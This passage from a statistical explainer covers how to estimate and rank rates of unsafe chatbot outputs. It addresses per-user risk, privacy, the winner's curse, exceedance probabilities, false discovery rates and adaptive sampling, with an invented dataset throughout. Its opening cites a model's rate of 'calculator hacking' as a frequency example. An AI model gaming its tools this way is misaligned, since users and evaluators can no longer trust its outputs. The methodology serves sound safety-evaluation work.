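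Such a rate still limits the share of users affected. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking, 35.2 per 100,000 replies, at most 3.5% of people who each receive 100 replies will encounter it. The share could be far lower if most cases come from a few people who often ask for calculations.

### Privacy and the labeling of individuals

Estimating risk per user requires linking each person's conversations, which privacy rules often prevent. Sharma and colleagues could analyze only single conversations. They estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs, but they can't say how many people that involves. Hicke and Tomlinson could link conversations through anonymized accounts, but reported only results aggregated over more than 200 users.

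The gamma-Poisson model needs only a table showing the number of users with each combination of messages sent and unsafe outputs received, without names or texts. But a rule that hides groups smaller than 200 would remove the dozen users in a million who had two unsafe outputs, who provide most of the evidence about the spread. A company can avoid this by fitting the model internally and publishing the estimates of c and d with their uncertainty.

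Another option is to recruit volunteers. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. The tool used a second language model to check each exchange for problems. A panel like this lets researchers link each person's exchanges with that person's consent, but 45 people are too few to study rare failures. If none of them experienced a particular kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar users affected would still be 6.4%.

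Labeling individuals as high-risk from linked records can also produce many false positives. In the gamma example, about 1.3% of all users have a rate above 1 in 1,000. Among users with one unsafe output in 20 messages, the share is 18%, so the label would be wrong for about four in five of them, even with a perfect judge.

Judge errors make such labels even less reliable. When Moore and colleagues checked 133 messages that an automatic judge had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. The messages came from people whose logs all showed signs of delusion, and the share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where violent thoughts are rarer. A false label could lead to a suspended account or a report to the authorities. Even a correct label may single out the person whom the model harmed, since the model produced the unsafe output. The operator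 can avoid judging individual users by changing how the model handles a kind of prompt, which protects everyone who sends it.

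## Identifying the riskiest prompts and regions

Operators need to know which prompts are worst before they can block or fix them. Sorting by raw misbehavior rate is unreliable, because a prompt can rank high through bad luck as well as real risk.

### The winner's curse

In the invented dataset, 12 of the 200 prompts gave at least three unsafe outputs in ten, and 40% of the outputs from those 12 were unsafe. If the evaluator drew ten new outputs from each of the 12, about 30% would be unsafe on average. This drop is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because the prompts with the highest measured rates tend to be ones whose rates were overestimated by chance.

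For roughly normal measurements, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement:

overstatement = share of variance due to chance × standard deviation of the measurements × κ

Here κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 independent outputs from each of 20 regions, whose true rates follow the Beta(2, 38) distribution used earlier. Chance accounts for two thirds of the variance in the raw rates, which have a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, and κ is 1.87. The worst-looking region would have a raw rate of about 16% but a true rate of about 9%.

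The same effect inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the leaders' 79.2% score. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Ranking prompts by raw rate also favors those with few outputs. In the Beta(0.2, 3.8) population, 1.8% of prompts have θ above 40%. The share with a raw rate of at least 40% is 2.1% when each prompt has 50 outputs and 5.8% when each has five. If half the prompts had five outputs and half had 50, nearly three quarters of the prompts with a raw rate of at least 40% would come from the half with five outputs.

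Partial pooling corrects the overstatement. The shrunken estimates for the 12 prompts average 30%, and choosing prompts by their results doesn't bias these estimates if the common distribution is right.

### Dangerous prompts that shrunken estimates miss

Shrinkage can push an uncertain prompt too far down the list. The next table shows four prompts from the same population with different numbers of outputs.

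| Prompt | Unsafe outputs | Raw rate | Shrunken estimate | Chance that θ is above 30% | Chance that θ is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 30% | 47% | 6% |
| 4 | 40 of 100 | 40% | 39% | 97% | 1% |

Prompt 4 has the highest shrunken estimate, but its 100 outputs make a θ above 50% very unlikely. Prompt 1 has a slightly lower estimate and a 24% chance that its θ is above 50%. An operator looking for prompts that fail more than half the time should test prompt 1 first, while an operator looking for failure rates above 30% should start with prompt 4.

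The last two columns are *exceedance probabilities*, the posterior probabilities that a prompt's θ is above a chosen limit. They depend on the whole posterior distribution, so they account for both the estimate and its uncertainty.

When every prompt has the same number of outputs, raw rates, shrunken estimates and most other sensible criteria rank the prompts in the same order, as Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) note in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*. The evaluator then only has to decide where to end the list.

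### A rule for each goal

| Goal | Sort by | End the list |
|---|---|---|
| Find the units above a fixed limit | Exceedance probability | At a cutoff that reflects the costs of the two kinds of error |
| Find the riskiest 5% | Probability of belonging to the top 5% | After 5% of the units |
| Rank all units | Expected rank | After the last unit |
| Keep false entries rare | Either of the first two probabilities | Before the estimated share of false entries passes the chosen maximum |

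For a fixed limit, the best cutoff follows from how much worse it is to miss a dangerous prompt than to list a harmless one. If it is nine times as bad, the evaluator should list every prompt with an exceedance probability above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

The probability that a unit belongs to the top 5% is harder to compute, because it depends on every other unit's θ. Lin and colleagues prove that, with many units, ranking by this probability gives nearly the same order as ranking by an exceedance probability, the probability that a unit's θ is above a given limit. The evaluator sets the limit so that the exceedance probabilities average 5% across all units. In the Beta(0.2, 3.8) population, this limit is about 26%.

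The limit used to rank prompts should match the evaluator's goal. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) describes an artificial population in which 5% of units have a true value of 5 and the rest have values of 0.5 or −1. With the same cap on false entries, sorting by the probability of being above zero found 39% of the top units, while sorting by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69%. A precisely measured unit can be almost certainly above zero even though it is almost certainly outside the top 5%. For the same reason, an evaluator looking for extreme prompts shouldn't sort by the evidence that θ is above average.

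A unit's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other unit is riskier. Lin and colleagues simulated 200 units whose noise variances differed by up to a factor of 100. Ranking by raw estimates gave 23% more squared error in the ranks than using expected ranks, but ranking by shrunken estimates gave less than 1% more. They recommend expected ranks for general use, and exceedance probabilities when the main goal is to find one extreme.

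### The effect of the limit on the list of prompts

The next table gives exceedance probabilities for the invented dataset, using the population's true parameters.

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | Number of prompts | Chance that θ is above 10% | Above 26% (top 5%) | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 27 | 33% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 11 | 68% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 90% | 35% | 2% |
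| 4 | 4 | 97% | 60% | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | over 99% | 80% | 16% |
| 6 | 2 | over 99% | 92% | 33% |

An evaluator who lists prompts with at least an 80% chance of exceeding the limit would list 12 for a limit of 10%, three for 26% and none for 50%. A population like this one typically has one or two prompts above 50% in every 200, but ten outputs are too few to identify them with 80% confidence.

Lowering the cutoff from 80% to 10% lengthens the list for the 26% limit from three prompts to 23. The longer list would contain most of the true top 5%, but about two thirds of its entries would be false positives. That may be acceptable if a person only has to read a few outputs for each prompt, but not if the operator blocks every prompt on the list.

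### Lists with few false entries

The *Bayesian false discovery rate* is the expected share of false entries in a list, given the data. If vᵢ is the probability that listed unit i belongs there, then

estimated false discovery rate = sum of (1 − vᵢ) over the list / number of units on the list

The evaluator adds units in order of vᵢ and stops before the rate exceeds the chosen maximum. *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) credits Müller and colleagues (2006) with showing that this kind of rule is optimal.

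The top 5% of the invented dataset should contain ten prompts, but the best list of ten has a false discovery rate of 39%. If the rate is capped at 20%, the list can include only four prompts. These are the three with five or more unsafe outputs and one of the four with exactly four unsafe outputs. Adding a fifth prompt would raise the rate from 19% to 23%. Since the data can't separate the four tied prompts, the evaluator has to pick one at random or, better, sample all four again.

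Such short lists are common. Gu and Koenker applied the method to death rates at 3,230 US kidney dialysis centers. Official ratings give the top grade to 22% of centers, so they selected the same share, or 711 centers. They estimated that about 43% of these didn't belong in the group. Limiting that share to 20% cut the list to 230. The sorting rule mattered much less than the amount of data. For the 4% of centers with the highest death rates, the estimated false discovery rate was 54% when sorting by raw estimates and 52% with the best rule.

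Lin and colleagues also found that optimal rules often classify poorly. In an earlier dialysis dataset, some centers ranked in the top 10% had only a 45% chance of truly being in the top 20%. The researchers recommend publishing error estimates with any ranking.

### Exceedance probabilities for regions

The three tested regions had 2 unsafe outputs in 10 (A), 3 in 20 (B) and 30 in 200 (C), and region D had no outputs. As before, C's 200 outputs count as 76 independent ones because they came from only 20 prompts. The first three columns of probabilities use the Beta(2, 38) prior, which has a mean of 5% and a strength of 40. The last two use priors with the same mean but different strengths.

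| Region | Above 5% | Above 10% | Above 15% | Above 10%, prior strength 20 | Above 10%, prior strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 26% | 5.1% | 43% | 7% |
| B | 83% | 28% | 4.7% | 44% | 8% |
| C | over 99% | 68% | 13% | 80% | 35% |
| D | 41% | 9% | 1.4% | 14% | 3% |

Suppose the operator lists every region whose rate is more likely than not above the limit. With the original prior, the list contains A, B and C for a limit of 5%, only C for 10%, and no region for 15%. A and B swap places in the ranking at the highest limit because A has fewer outputs and so a wider range of plausible rates.

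The prior can also change the decision. At the 10% limit, C is on the list with a prior strength of 20 or 40 but not with 100. Data from a handful of regions can't determine the prior strength, so an evaluator should show the results for several plausible values. If a region stays on the list under all of them, the operator can act with more confidence. C doesn't, so more testing of it would be better.

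The expected ranks under the original prior, with 1 as the riskiest, are 1.5 for C, 2.5 for B, 2.6 for A and 3.4 for D. C is probably riskier than B, but there is a 23% chance that B is riskier. The difference between A and B is negligible, which a table of whole-number ranks would hide.

### Confidence sets for ranks

The Bayesian rules depend on the common distribution. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a frequentist alternative that doesn't. A 95% *confidence set for a rank* is a range of positions computed by a method whose ranges include the true rank in at least 95% of repeated samples.

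*csranks* (2024), which describes a package for the statistical language R, explains the construction. The analyst calculates confidence intervals for the differences between one region and all the others, wide enough that all of them contain the true differences 95% of the time. If an interval excludes zero, one of the two regions is clearly riskier than the other. For example, if 3 of 19 other regions are clearly riskier than a given region and 12 are clearly safer, its rank is between 4 and 8.

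The package can also calculate sets that cover all the ranks at once, or a set of regions that contains the true top few. The second option suits an operator who doesn't want to miss any of the five riskiest regions and can tolerate some extra ones.

These sets are often wide. For regions A, B and C, every pairwise interval would include zero, so each region could have any rank from 1 to 3. Mogstad and colleagues found fairly precise ranks for the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility, but much less informative ones for all zones or for smaller areas such as counties. An evaluator who splits topics into ever finer regions will have the same problem.

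Bootstrap versions of these intervals rely on large samples, so they are weaker when most counts are zero or one. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives confidence sets for ranks that are valid at any sample size when the counts add up to one total, such as votes split between parties. These sets would suit a ranking of topics by their share of all unsafe outputs, but not a ranking by failure rate. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) extends the finite-sample guarantee to a broader class of models.

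### Choosing the next output

Most prompts are clearly below any worrying limit after a few outputs, so more outputs are most useful for the doubtful ones. Kher and colleagues developed a method that chooses each new output to reduce uncertainty about the number of prompts above a limit. It works as follows:

1. Give each prompt a beta prior and update it with the outputs so far.
2. Calculate each prompt's exceedance probability, e. The count of prompts above the limit has a variance equal to the sum of e × (1 − e).
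3. For each prompt, calculate what e would become after one more unsafe output and after one more safe output. Weight the two resulting values of e × (1 − e) by the estimated chances of those outputs, and subtract the result from the current value. This is the expected drop in variance.
4. Sample the prompt with the largest expected drop, judge the output, update that prompt's posterior and repeat.

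In the invented dataset, with the Beta(0.2, 3.8) prior and a limit of 26%, the next output should be sampled from a prompt with three unsafe outputs in ten. Its exceedance probability is 35%. Another unsafe output would raise that probability to 53%, and a safe one would lower it to 30%. The expected drop in variance is 0.0100, compared with 0.0097 for a prompt with four unsafe outputs, 0.0012 for one with six, and 0.000007 for one with none.

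Kher and colleagues replayed stored outputs 1,000 times to compare this method with sampling every prompt equally often. To reach the same accuracy, the adaptive method needed 43% to 44% fewer outputs on average on the agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. The savings on the agent benchmarks ranged from 20% to 67%, depending on the limit. A version that adds randomness to explore prompts that look less useful did slightly worse.

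On JailbreakBench, the method did not reduce the sampling needed to count prompts refused more than 95% of the time. Nearly all the prompts met that threshold, but confirming this took many outputs for each one, so there was no small group of prompts on which to concentrate the sampling. With refusal thresholds from 50% to 80%, a few outputs were enough to classify most prompts, and the method reduced sampling by 54% to 84%. It is therefore better at finding prompts that often fail than at certifying that nearly all prompts are very safe.

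These savings measure how quickly the estimate approaches the one the same model would give with all the stored outputs. When the researchers measured error against a count of raw rates above the limit, the advantage on the agent benchmarks nearly disappeared. That count is noisy with only 20 stored outputs per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the adaptive method fails.

The method also assumes that prompts are independent, so ten unsafe outputs to one request don't change its estimates for close paraphrases. It also fixes each prompt's prior in advance. On JailbreakBench, after an average of five outputs per prompt, switching between five symmetric priors changed the average error in the estimated count by about 70 of the 100 prompts. A prior learned from all the prompts would be less arbitrary, but each new output would then change the estimates for every prompt, so the evaluator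 would have to refit α and β from time to time.

### Searching through many regions

An evaluator may look for risky regions by trying many combinations of topic, language and prompt length. Suppose there are 1,000 such combinations with 20 independent outputs each, and all have a true misbehavior rate of 5%. Two or three of them would be expected to have a raw rate of 25% or more by chance. Reporting only those would make an ordinary model look as if it had serious weak spots.

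A hierarchical model can correct for the search for the riskiest regions if the evaluator fits it to all 1,000. The estimated variation between regions would be little more than expected by chance, and nearly every region's estimated rate would be about 5%. If the evaluator fits the model only to the ten worst-looking regions, it will shrink their estimates towards a group mean that is too high. Overlapping regions need extra care, because the same few unsafe outputs can make "chemistry", "chemistry in French" and "long chemistry prompts" all look risky.

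### Confirmation on fresh data

The most convincing check is to fix the list and the limit, then collect new data. For a claim about particular prompts, new outputs for those prompts are enough. The raw rate in the new data is free of the winner's curse because the evaluator chose the prompts before seeing that data. Combining old and new outputs in the model gives a more precise estimate, but it again relies on the prior.

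Supporting a claim about a whole region requires testing new prompts, because sampling more outputs for region C's 20 tested prompts would reveal little about the rest of the region. Testing 100 new prompts twice each would give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for the regional rate, compared with 3.7 for testing 20 new prompts ten times each.

If the evaluator can't collect new data, they can use half the existing prompts to choose the worst regions and the other half to estimate those regions' rates. Xu and colleagues used such splits to check their correction for luck on 14 benchmarks. The top-ranked model's score in the first half differed from its score in the second by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.7 points. Splitting leaves less data for both steps, so it works poorly when a region has only a few prompts.

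People should still read some of the flagged outputs before an operator blocks anything, because a judge can repeat its false flags on fresh data.

### What to report

A ranking should include the limit, the prior, the number of regions searched, and the number of prompts and outputs behind each entry. A published list should also include an estimated false discovery rate, and any confirmation results should appear separately from the data used to choose the entries. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a range of plausible ranks for each entry. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each had an 80% range of ranks from 1 to 6, and 13 entries were too close to separate from the top.

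For region C, a report could read: "Of 200 outputs from 20 prompts, 30 were unsafe. The estimated rate is 11.6%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 18%. The probability that the rate is above 10% is 68%, but other reasonable priors give probabilities from 35% to 80%. We selected this region from four and have not yet tested it on new prompts."
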